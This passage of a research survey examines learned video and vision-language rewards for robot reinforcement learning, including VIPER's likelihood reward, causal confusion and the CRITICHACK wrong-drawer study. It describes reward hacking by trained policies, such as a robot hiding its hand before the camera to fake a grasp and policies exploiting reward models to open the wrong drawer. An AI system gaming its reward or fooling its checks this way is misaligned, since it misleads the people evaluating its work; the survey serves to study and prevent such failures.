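response = (value after − value before) / (value before + a small constant)

ViVa detected 64% of the milestones and the vision-language value model detected 40%, where a positive response counts as a detection. ViVa's values also followed the order of the frames more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.72 for the vision-language model.

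A model whose values went up or down at random would detect about half of the milestones, so ViVa's 64% was moderately better than chance and its rival's score somewhat worse. A model whose values always rose would detect all of them, so a full test also has to check that the value falls after a mistake. Lv and colleagues made this check for the familiar tasks but not for trousers, because they consider detecting errors on new objects too difficult without more pretraining.

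On trousers, ViVa's detection rate fell well below the 99% of milestones it had detected on shirts. The rival had detected only 41% on shirts, so its rate had little room to fall. Lv and colleagues did not train a policy to fold trousers, and they leave to future work the pretraining that they expect to improve transfer between tasks.

### What stayed familiar

Most of these tests change only one thing. The Panda worked on a task that the Sawyer had demonstrated at the same simulated table, and the grey cheetah ran across the same plain floor as the orange one. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would face a new drawer, different light and a different camera angle all at once. Even a small turn of the camera can change VIPER's reward considerably, and none of the training tests here changes the viewpoint.

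Most of the systems also received some information about the new settings, so these were not entirely new. XIPER had 50 episodes of random movement by the agent's new body, Diffusion Reward had a signal indicating success on the new task, and AnimateDiff had expert videos of other tasks with the same arm. Collecting this information may be reasonable in practice, but any comparison with a hand-written reward should include the effort it takes.

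All the trial-and-error training in these new settings took place in simulation. A direct test on a real robot would train several policies, guided only by the video model, on a task missing from the expert videos and compare them with policies that receive only the exploration bonus.

The most ambitious goal is to learn rewards from ordinary internet video, and the VIPER and XIPER papers both cite its abundance as a motivation. The evidence so far comes from more selective sources. AnimateDiff learned motion from WebVid-10M, a large dataset of captioned videos. The value models VIP and the older ViVa by Dashora and colleagues learned from Ego4D. In GenReward, Wang and colleagues used real-robot footage for simulated tasks but kept the benchmark's own reward.

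None of these studies trains a likelihood or entropy reward on unfiltered internet video and then uses it to teach a robot. In such video, people abandon tasks, cameras move and editors cut between scenes, so a likely continuation need not be a successful one. XIPER's method would not solve this, because its translator also needs footage of the expert moving randomly in the same setting, which people rarely record.

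## How predictable behaviour differs from successful behaviour

A likelihood reward is higher for more probable video, on the assumption that probable video shows the task getting done. But a video is often probable because of some other feature, a proxy that accompanies success in the training data but is not success itself. In the boat race, the game's designers chose the proxy when they gave points for hitting targets. Nobody chooses the proxy with a video model, because the model learns whatever regularities the expert videos contain, and the reward depends on all of them.

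### The scoreboard in Pong and the ball in Breakout

The *Pong* agent's erratic play after a lost point came from such a regularity. The opponent's score was always zero in the model's training videos, so the model learned to predict that zero just as it learned to predict a paddle meeting the ball. When the agent loses a point, the new digit stays on the screen and, as Escontrela and colleagues note, makes the later rewards noisier, whatever the agent does with its paddle. The agent loses points all the time early on, so much of its early training takes place with scores that never appeared in those videos.

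Covering the scoreboard improved results in the other Atari games too. It worked because a person knew that the digits were irrelevant and they appeared in the same place in every frame. In a kitchen, the irrelevant details might include the daylight or a mug on the counter, and nobody can list them all in advance.

*Breakout* has the opposite problem, because a network that compresses frames can leave out a relevant detail, the ball. The ball covers only a few pixels, so the network can reproduce almost the whole frame without it. If the codes are the same with and without the ball, the reward is also the same, and the agent receives as much for missing the ball as for returning it, at least until the miss changes something larger on the screen.

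A finer grid of codes preserves the ball but leaves room for fewer earlier frames. The transformer reads 1,024 codes for both the simulated bodies (16 frames of 64 codes) and the robot arms (four frames of 256 codes). The Atari model has the finer grid and the longer window, for a total of 4,096 codes. Because a transformer compares each code with every earlier one, four times as many codes require about 16 times as many comparisons. Escontrela and colleagues list this trade-off among VIPER's limitations.

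### Why a motionless arm scores well

Suppose a frame has 64 codes. If the robot arm stays still, the next frame is almost a copy of the last one, and the model might give every code a probability of 0.99. If the arm moves, the eight codes around it change. The model can't tell exactly how far the arm will travel, so it might give each of these a probability of only 0.3. The likelihood rewards are

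still frame: 64 ln 0.99 ≈ −0.6

moving frame: 56 ln 0.99 + 8 ln 0.3 ≈ −10.2

An expert would produce the moving frame, which earns 9.6 nats less than a still one. The agent never recovers this loss, because when the arm rests after opening the drawer, each frame earns about −0.6, the same as if the arm had never moved. If opening the drawer takes 50 moving steps, the agent ends up about 480 nats behind one that leaves the drawer shut.

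A good model would give stillness a low probability whenever an expert would move. At the full frame rate, VIPER's model did not do this, and the robot arms rarely moved under its policies. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the arm moved very little between neighbouring frames because the simulator's control frequency was high and the arm accelerated slowly at the start of each demonstration.

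The codes make this worse. In the 16 × 16 grid, each code covers a patch four pixels wide. If the edge of the arm moves one pixel per step, it enters a new patch only once every four steps. Suppose the model cannot tell where in the patch the edge is, and that experts occasionally pause. Its probabilities might then be:

| Time between frames | Edge stays in its patch | Edge enters the next patch |
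|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.75 (reward −0.29) | 0.25 (reward −1.39) |
| 4 steps | 0.05 (reward −3.00) | 0.95 (reward −0.05) |

At the full frame rate, an expert is more likely to stay put than to move from one frame to the next, even in the middle of a movement. Staying put becomes unlikely when only every fourth frame is used, which is probably why skipping frames worked, both in training the video model and in computing the rewards.

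Skipping frames also makes a four-frame window span 12 steps instead of 3. The longer window shows more clearly that the arm is moving, which makes a sudden stop less probable. But if the agent has kept still for the whole window, the frames look like the start of a demonstration, before the arm has picked up speed, and staying still may be probable again.

The same problem arose when Escontrela and colleagues tried a network that predicts compressed features of the coming frames instead of codes. The agent's reward rises as the network's prediction error falls. This reward is a published curiosity bonus with the sign reversed, so it encourages the agent to avoid anything the network predicts poorly. Like the network trained on *Super Mario Bros.*, this one makes a single prediction, which is most accurate when nothing happens. Agents trained with it often settled into a fixed pose.

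### Avoiding whatever is random

Suppose a television is on behind the drawer. It takes up four codes in each frame, each equally likely to be any of ten patterns. Even with a perfect model, the reward falls by 4 ln 10, or 9.2 nats, at every step in which the television is in view. If the robot can avoid this loss by pushing a box in front of the screen, it gains almost as much reward per step as it would by never moving its arm. Escontrela and colleagues warn more generally that when the environment or the demonstrations are random, the agent may prefer situations in which the model is less uncertain, even if they are worse for the task.

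The full KL divergence avoids this flaw because the television adds 9.2 nats to both the cross-entropy and the entropy of the agent's own video, and the two increases cancel. They still cancel in FORM, which subtracts a model of the agent's own observations, but not in VIPER, which replaces the entropy term with an exploration bonus.

The novelty bonus can have the reverse problem. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) describes how an agent that seeks novelty can get stuck in front of a source of pure noise, known as the noisy-TV problem. Here the likelihood reward favours hiding the television and the novelty bonus favours watching it, so the robot's behaviour depends on how the two are weighted.

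Some researchers have made the preference for certainty the whole reward. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reward an agent for reaching states that resemble those it has already visited in the same episode:

r_t = ln p_{t−1}(s_t)

Here p_{t−1} is a simple distribution that the program refits after every step to the states so far. The method uses no expert videos. In *Tetris*, where new blocks keep arriving, the agent learned to clear rows because this keeps the board in a familiar condition. It played almost perfectly, about as well as an agent trained on the task reward. Other agents learned to dodge fireballs in *Doom* and to stop a simulated humanoid from sliding over a cliff. Novelty-seeking agents did badly at these tasks because they were rewarded for new patterns of blocks and new kinds of fall.

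All these worlds become disordered unless the agent acts. To measure this, Berseth and colleagues compared the entropy of the states visited by three agents, one minimising surprise, one seeking novelty and one acting at random. Compared with random play, seeking novelty raised the entropy by 1.5 in *Tetris* and 17.2 in the Atari game *Berzerk*, while minimising surprise lowered it by 11.9 in *Tetris* and 2.9 in *Berzerk*. They expect minimising surprise to do poorly in games like *Berzerk* and in most Atari games. A closed drawer is more like *Berzerk* than *Tetris*, because it stays shut if the robot does nothing.

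Hugessen and colleagues built two small worlds, one where minimising surprise leads to success and one where it doesn't. In the first, butterflies fly about at random, and an agent that minimises surprise learns to catch them because that leaves fewer moving things. In the second, a maze where nothing moves, the same agent stands still. An agent that maximises surprise finds its way through the maze but avoids the butterflies.

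Their fix is to let the agent switch. At the start of each episode, a simple selection rule decides whether the agent will minimise or maximise surprise, and afterwards the rule receives the feedback

f = |H_agent − H_random| / |H_random|

where H is the entropy of the states visited. The rule comes to favour whichever aim moves the entropy further from what random actions produce. With it, agents consistently found the goal in the maze. But the feedback measures control over the entropy, which need not mean success. On a small butterfly map, catching the butterflies and avoiding them changed the entropy by about the same amount, so the feedback gave little reason to prefer catching.

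### The dark room

Philosophers and psychologists have debated the same problem for theories of the brain. According to predictive processing, the mind's main aim is to reduce its prediction errors. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, object that a person with this aim should sit in a dark, empty room, where almost nothing happens. Hunger would give the person no reason to leave, because it is easy to predict in such a room.

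One reply is that surprise depends on the model used to make predictions. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) distinguishes the entropy of an agent's states, H[S], from their surprise under a particular model, H[S|m]. A creature whose model includes regular meals would find a long stay in a dark room very surprising. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark add in *Controlled Optimism* (2020) that useful predictions are optimistic, so that people act to make them come true. Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences* (2020) that minimising surprise over a long period requires exploring now, because what an agent learns outside the room makes later surprises rarer.

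Sun and Firestone reply in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020) that "optimistic" only means that people predict what they desire, so the theory brings back the desires it was meant to replace. They also object that nobody has specified how long the long period is. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024), which is more sympathetic to the theory, makes the related point that an agent that expects to sit in the dark would be just as "optimistic" about staying there.

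The objection about desires matters less for a reward, because an engineer wants a place to specify the goal. VIPER's predictions are optimistic in this sense, since people selected videos of success for its training. Berseth and colleagues similarly gave their *Tetris* agent's model a picture of a desired board at the start, such as a checkerboard, and the agent arranged the blocks to match. The discount factor sets the length of the period. In one of Berseth and colleagues' games, an agent went through a surprising search for hidden doors to reach a room that its pursuers could not enter, but it found the room only when the researchers added an exploration bonus.

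For video rewards, the best defence against the dark room problem is a frozen model trained on videos of successful behaviour. This defence works only if the model assigns low likelihood to dark rooms and other scenes it has never seen.

### When unfamiliar images look more likely

Image models often fail this requirement. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then measured its likelihood for other images. They express it in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood:

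| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| Photographs used in training | 3.386 |
| New photographs from the same collection | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |
| Images of a single constant colour | 0.589 |

The model gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training data, which contained no house numbers. The gap was one bit per dimension, or about 3,000 bits per image, because each image consists of 3,072 numbers. Other kinds of model gave the same result, including one that predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as VIPER's transformer predicts codes. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models did not help.

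The Gaussian formula from the *Super Mario Bros.* example is enough to explain the effect. It subtracts from each pixel's log-likelihood the squared distance from the mean, divided by twice the variance. This averages 0.5 nats for training pixels, but only 0.25 for pixels from a collection with the same mean and half the variance, and it is zero for a pixel exactly at the mean. House numbers have roughly the same average colours as the CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less. Nalisnick and colleagues were able to raise the likelihood of either collection by making its images greyer. Grey images play the same role here as the run of heads in the weighted coin example.

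For a robot, the equivalent of the grey image might be a blank wall. A video model could give a low probability to the moment when the camera turns from the drawer to the wall, but the agent pays that cost only once. After a few frames of wall, more wall is easy to predict. Nobody designed the reward to favour walls, and an engineer who compares expert videos with random movement might never notice. (Likelihood can also err in the other direction, as when VIPER underrated new expert videos.)

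A possible fix is to reward typical likelihoods instead of high ones. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) propose a test that compares the likelihood of new data with the range the model normally gives. It detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases. A reward based on this test would penalise the motionless arm if −0.6 is far from what the model gives a moving expert. It would be a weaker guide in another respect, because a clumsy movement can have the same likelihood as a skilled one.

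In *LikePhys*, Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025) tested 12 video diffusion models on pairs of computer-generated clips, one physically possible and one impossible. An impossible clip might show a ball bouncing too high or a shadow disappearing. The researchers added the same noise to both clips and measured how well the model estimated it, using a smaller error as a proxy for a higher likelihood. They kept the lighting, textures and camera the same within each pair because appearance also affects likelihood.

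The best model, Hunyuan T2V, ranked the impossible clip above the possible one in 43.6% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The worst, AnimateDiff, did so in 60.8%. TADPoLe uses AnimateDiff to compute its rewards for walking, but those rewards depend on how a text changes the model's estimates, so the figure does not apply to them directly. Error rates also varied by subject, and the largest Wan2.1 model was wrong on 13% of the pendulum pairs and 64% of the river pairs.

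Yuan and colleagues report that larger models generally do better, and generators released since then may have improved further. They also tested general models, which were not trained on expert video as VIPER's model was. Even so, their results are a reason not to treat a generator's likelihood as a measure of whether events make sense. Training on expert video does not guarantee that it is one, since Li and colleagues found that VIPER's reward changed more in response to lighting than to shuffled frames.

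### Features that accompany success

A reward model trained directly on judgments of success might seem to escape these problems, because it doesn't reward predictability at all. But it can learn from the wrong feature, an error known as causal confusion. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of attempts. A program made the comparisons from the true reward, so they contained no human mistakes. The researchers then trained policies on the learned and the true rewards:

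| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the bad policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the good policy did, so poor training of the policies does not explain the failures.

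For feeding, most of the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, when it should have used the absolute distance. With the spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth, at the mouth, and 10 cm behind it, the two versions give:

| Reward | In front | At the mouth | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative absolute distance | −10 | 0 | −10 |
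| Negative signed distance | −10 | 0 | +10 |

Predictable and successful behaviour are nearly the same in the recordings, but in training the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the reward model's training data, and the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it at speeds absent from that data.

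Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the joint speeds, greatly improved reaching, much as covering the scoreboard helped in *Pong*. It did not help feeding, where the misleading input was the distance, which the reward needs. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for leaving the range of the training data, but performance got worse because the policy exploited the network that computed the penalty. A likelihood reward is much the same kind of penalty, so adding one to repair another learned reward could fail in the same way.

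These experiments used lists of measurements instead of video, but images contain many more features that can accompany success. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that had to pull a book from a shelf, either horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each movement usually went with one background colour, and the policy later failed because of the background. A method that trains classifiers to separate failed from successful states appeared to identify the stacked book as the cause. The researchers used another method, which looks for the demonstrations that caused the failures, to rebalance the data and reached 84% success.

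General vision-language models make similar-looking mistakes. In one case from Lee and colleagues, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a perfect score to an attempt that ended with the toy monkey held above the towel rather than placed on it. The model may have relied on the toy being near the towel, which usually accompanies success, but one example can't establish this.

An agent can learn the wrong behaviour even when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes an example from the game *CoinRun*, where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training and agents can learn to run to the right instead of to the coin. Fixing the reward model would not help, because the policy itself has learned the proxy. The remedy is to vary the coin's position during training.

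### Solutions better than the expert's

An agent could improve on an expert, and earn more reward, by making the same movement somewhat faster. Using the same invented numbers as for the still arm, suppose the expert opens the drawer in 50 moving steps and then rests for 50. Its video earns 50 × −10.2 plus 50 × −0.6, or about −542 nats. An agent that needs only 30 moving steps can rest for 70, so it earns more than the expert if each moving frame earns more than about −16.6. Each of the eight changing codes could then have a probability as low as 0.14 instead of 0.3.

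A new method is much less likely to earn a high reward. If the robot hooks the handle with its wrist, which no expert did, the eight codes might have a probability of 0.001 each. Every moving frame then earns −55.8, and 30 of them lower the total reward by about 1,675 nats, however neatly the drawer opens. An improvement and a mistake earn the same reward if they are equally unfamiliar.

The published results don't include a clear case of VIPER surpassing its experts. It performed nearly as well as the agents that produced the simulated-body and Atari videos, and the researchers did not compare it with the motion planner that produced the robot-arm videos.

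Other designs give the agent more room to improve on the behaviour in the training videos. Diffusion Reward gives its video model a small weight and adds a full point for success, so an unusual method that works can still earn a high reward. A value model that estimates the remaining time can favour a faster method, if its estimates are accurate for movements that were not in its training data.

Berseth and colleagues suggest that penalising unfamiliar behaviour could also protect against a badly specified reward, because agents often exploit such a reward in ways its designer never imagined. For example, a boat circling in a lagoon looks nothing like a recording of a race, so a likelihood reward could lower the total reward for circling, provided that the model gives those frames a low likelihood.

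## What happens when a policy is trained hard against a learned visual reward

Reinforcement learning searches for behavior that increases reward, so a rare scoring mistake can become a policy's main source of reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case. People watched clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects, and their judgments determined its reward. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on camera.

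The reward came from a method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published the same year. A person watches two clips of one or two seconds each and picks the better one. A network learns to predict a reward for every step so that the totals for the two clips, R₁ and R₂, explain the person's choices:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

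If the predicted rewards for two clips total 2 and 1, the network assigns a 73% probability to the person preferring the first. The agent trains on the predicted reward while people keep comparing new clips. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

In the grasping case, the network may have predicted people's judgments well. Those judgments were wrong because depth is hard to judge in a flat picture, so more of them would not have helped. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

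The network can also cause failures. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, their *Pong* agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Early clips show only a beginner's play, so they reveal little about what a competent player should do next. The researchers conclude that people generally need to keep giving feedback as the agent learns. A frozen reward, such as VIPER's, is not updated with such feedback.

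### Low average error, large loss

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) covers this problem for learned rewards in general. A learned reward can have a small error on its training data and still lead to a policy with high regret, which is the gap between the true return of the best possible policy and that of the trained policy.

A policy can fail completely even when the reward model it is trained against has a low average error. Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 recorded attempts at opening a drawer, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. It scores 990 correctly. In the other ten, the gripper hides a shut drawer from the camera and the model gives a 1, so its average error is only 0.01. But a policy that always hides the drawer earns the full reward and never succeeds, so its regret is the maximum possible. If the recordings contained no such attempts,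 the measured error would be zero and the policy could still fail in the same way.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, also describes how training concentrates the policy on behaviour that the reward model overrates. A reward model that is accurate on average can therefore still produce a poor policy.

In simulated tests by Lee and colleagues, more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 between reward accuracy and policy performance. But a correlation with overall performance does not show what a policy does when it fails.

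### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that developed TADPoLe, examined those failures directly in *CRITICHACK*. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed at the task but pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further. The simulator's measurements, which the reward models could not access, determined the outcome of each attempt.

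The starting policy, learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning for 40 rounds of 126 attempts, with a single reward at the end of each attempt. They used two frozen vision-language reward models, Robometer and RoboReward-8B. As a control, they trained the same policy on the true reward, which was how far the middle drawer had opened as a fraction of 54 mm, capped at 1.

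| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True reward | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures increased in all five training runs with Robometer. The increase was 9.2 points larger than in the five runs with the true reward (95% interval about 5 to 13 points). Three more runs with each reward gave a similar result. Policies trained on the two rewards had moved about equally far from the starting policy, so the extra failures were not simply due to the Robometer policies changing more.

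Robometer's published recipe penalizes the robot for every step, adds the model's estimate of progress to the reward, and ends the attempt when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. Ending an attempt stops the penalties, so training favors reaching that threshold. On a separate set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures reached it, compared with 73% of successes.

The researchers also started from a second policy that had already been trained somewhat on learned rewards. Training with Robometer raised its success rate by 8.4 points and its rate of wrong-object failures by 3.8, while training with the true reward raised success by 13.3 points and slightly lowered wrong-object failures. The increases under Robometer came from attempts that had previously failed in some other way. When the researchers compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after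 Robometer training, 302 of these had become successes and 189 had become wrong-object failures.

The effect also appeared on a real robot arm with a full-size copy of the cabinet. The policies had trained only in simulation, and each kind made 120 attempts. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of attempts before reinforcement learning, 10.0% after training on the true reward, and 24.2% after training on Robometer. Success rose from 10.8% to 20.0% with the true reward and to 17.5% with Robometer. The 14-point gap in wrong-drawer rates between the two rewards has a wide interval, from about 4 to 25 points, but each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three trained on the true reward.

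### Why accuracy and success both looked fine

Engineers commonly test a reward model by checking whether it separates successes from failures. Luo and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which looks good.

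But most of the failures were easy to recognise. Of the 424 failures, 352 made little or no progress on either drawer, and only 72 were wrong-object failures. Robometer's AUROC was 0.914 for successes against the easy failures and 0.539 for successes against wrong-object failures, close to guessing. The overall figure is the weighted average:

(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 ≈ 0.850

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76.

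Luo and colleagues also gave Robometer the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all the scores dropped almost to zero, so Robometer was using the instruction. But when the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, higher than the 0.68 they got under the correct instruction. Attempts that opened the top drawer averaged only 0.60. Robometer recognised the kind of action but not which drawer the instruction meant. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake.

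The usual check during training is whether the success rate rises. Here it rose from 17% to 27%, which looks encouraging, but the policy was now opening the wrong drawer in a quarter of its attempts.

### When an outcome outscores its competitors

Luo and colleagues explain the double increase with a standard result about training with a penalty for change. Let π₀ be the probabilities that the starting policy gives to each possible attempt τ, and π those of the trained policy. Suppose training maximises

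average reward under π − b × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where a smaller b means stronger optimisation. At the best π, the quantity r(τ) − b ln[π(τ)/π₀(τ)] must be the same for every attempt. Otherwise, moving a little probability from an attempt with a lower value to one with a higher value would improve the total. Solving for π gives

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/b)

Adding up all the attempts that end in an outcome c, such as a success or a wrong-object failure, gives

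p(c) ∝ p₀(c) × E[exp(r/b) | c]

Here p₀(c) is how often the outcome occurred before training, and E averages over attempts with that outcome.

When b is large, exp(r/b) is close to 1 + r/b, and the formula simplifies to

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) × [1 + (average reward for c − average reward for all attempts) / b]

Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts, even if successful attempts score higher.

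On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. This leaves an average of about 0.18 for the other failures, which made up 68.7% of attempts. If every attempt with the same outcome had the same score, then with b = 1 the weights would be

success: 0.172 × exp(0.64) ≈ 0.326

wrong-object failure: 0.141 × exp(0.61) ≈ 0.260

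other failure: 0.687 × exp(0.18) ≈ 0.822

Dividing each by their total, 1.408, gives the table's first row after the start. The other rows use the same calculation for stronger optimisation.

| b | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 31% | 0% |

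Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common as they replace the low-scoring failures. Wrong-object failures start to decline only once the average reward rises above 0.61, when almost no other failures remain. The real training runs with Robometer ended at about 27% success and 25% wrong-object failures, fairly close to the row for b = 0.5.

Real scores vary within each outcome, so Luo and colleagues also applied the formula to the 512 individual scores, choosing b to match the increase in reward during training. The formula predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The actual increases, averaged over eight runs, were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula was less accurate for larger changes. When the reward was a success classifier, it predicted a 33-point rise in success, about twice the actual rise. The formula can only redistribute probability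 among attempts that the starting policy already makes, whereas training also creates new behaviour. The training algorithm also limited the size of each update instead of applying the formula's penalty.

A separate theory for language models leads to a similar condition. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of outputs. When the outputs have unrelated features, the quantity that determines an output's probability grows at a rate equal to

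current probability × (its reward − current average reward)

A wrong score below the starting average therefore does little harm, unless it belongs to the best output. An error on a very rare output also has little effect if training is short enough. Errors are damaging when they give above-average rewards to bad outputs that the policy already produces fairly often, as Robometer did for the wrong drawer.

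Shang and colleagues also show that some reward errors can speed up training. If a policy often produces mediocre outputs, rewarding them accurately can delay the discovery of better ones, so scoring them too low can help. This may matter for value models, because a robot that often opens a drawer halfway could settle for the partial reward.

Strong optimisation can produce a different pattern because the highest scores matter more than the averages. In a restricted version of the drawer experiment, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise, each of which moved the robot somewhat differently. Wrong-object failures had some of the highest scores. In one run with Robometer, these failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. Training on the true reward raised successes to 54. An engineer would notice this failure because success falls,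 but would miss the milder one in the main experiment.

### Two cubes and a choice of position

The second task tested whether the rule can predict a failure before training. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. Half of the demonstrations for the starting policy had stacked the decoy, and the policy largely chose a cube by its position. Picking the decoy's position more often therefore meant picking the target's less often, so the researchers compared the average score for stacking the decoy with the score for stacking the target, not with the average for all attempts.

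Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube it was. When the decoy was a slightly different red, this preference outweighed the difference in colour:

| Position of the target | Score for target stacks | Score for decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0.67 | 20% → 69% |
| Second | 0.73 | 0.52 | 18% → 0% |

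Luo and colleagues predicted both results before training. In the first arrangement, policies trained on the true reward stopped stacking the decoy altogether. The researchers also correctly predicted no increase in a third arrangement, which mixed red and blue decoys with the target in the first position. In that arrangement, the difference between the blue and red cubes mattered more than the position.

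The prediction depends on which competitor the decoy stacks are compared with. In the second arrangement, decoy stacks scored 0.52, well above the average of 0.34 for all attempts. Comparing them with that average would have predicted more decoy stacks, but they disappeared.

### A check before training

Checking for this problem takes far less work than training a policy. An engineer runs the starting policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores every attempt with the reward model. If the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the other attempts, training will probably make them more common.

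The check was right in all nine of Luo and colleagues' main studies, predicting an increase in five and no increase in four. The researchers made seven of these predictions before training. One training run took 5,040 attempts, while each prediction needed only 120 to 512, few enough for a person to label the videos by hand when no simulator measurements exist. On videos of the real robot, Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall, so the check would have predicted the increase there too.

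The nine correct predictions are encouraging, but they come from only two tasks, and several use the same starting policy. The engineer must also know which failure to look for and which attempts it would replace. Comparing the failure with the wrong attempts can reverse the prediction, as happened with the cubes. The check also can't flag a failure that never occurs in the starting policy's attempts, because that failure has no average score to compare. For example, it would have missed the grasping robot's failure if the robot had never held its hand in front of an object before training.

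### Putting the other drawers back

A reward that fails the check needs to change, since training more gently only slows the increase. One remedy is a success classifier trained on labelled attempts. For the second starting policy, such a classifier gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.05, below the overall average of 0.12. Training on it raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. However, the classifier was trained on 384 attempts labelled by the simulator.

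Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no outcome labels. After each attempt in simulation, the program re-renders the eight moments that Robometer scores. In each one, it moves every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position and leaves the robot and the named object in place. A robot that wrongly pulled out the upper drawer now appears beside an unchanged cabinet. On the starting policy's attempts, the average score for wrong-object failures dropped from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes only fell from 0.64 to 0.61.

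With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, both about the same as with the true reward. In the cube arrangement where Robometer had caused the most trouble, the policies stopped stacking the decoy and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, policies trained with this reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts, less than half as often as policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores. Both sets of policies succeeded about equally often.

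Rendering the pictures a second time without moving the objects back did not help, so the benefit came from resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved by more than 1 mm, made the drawer policy much worse, and after training on it the robot succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts. The rule would have withheld reward from 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, because the robot had nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm in each of them.

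The repair requires a simulator that can move each object separately. Such a simulator usually also has the position of the middle drawer, from which a program can calculate the true reward directly. The repair is therefore most useful when success is hard to express as a formula but it is clear which objects should not count. The repair also hides side effects. A robot that breaks a glass on the way to the drawer would get the same reward as a careful one, because the reset puts the glass back. If the robot had to move a chair to reach the drawer, the pictures would still show the chair in the way after the robot had moved it.

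Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on videos in which a robot performs the instructed action on another object. RoboReward's training data already include videos paired with instructions the robot did not carry out, and its labelling guide assigns the lowest score when the robot handled the wrong object. Yet RoboReward-8B scored the starting policy's wrong-object failures at an average equivalent to 4.8 out of 5, the same as its successes. The training data probably need more objects as similar as two drawers of one cabinet.

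### False positives without special training

Engineers often use a general vision-language model as a reward zero-shot, meaning without training it for that role. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL whether a video of a simulated robot showed a completed task. When they trained a policy on the model's answers for a nut-assembly task, the predicted reward rose but the policy never succeeded. The model often classified the task as complete too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the object.

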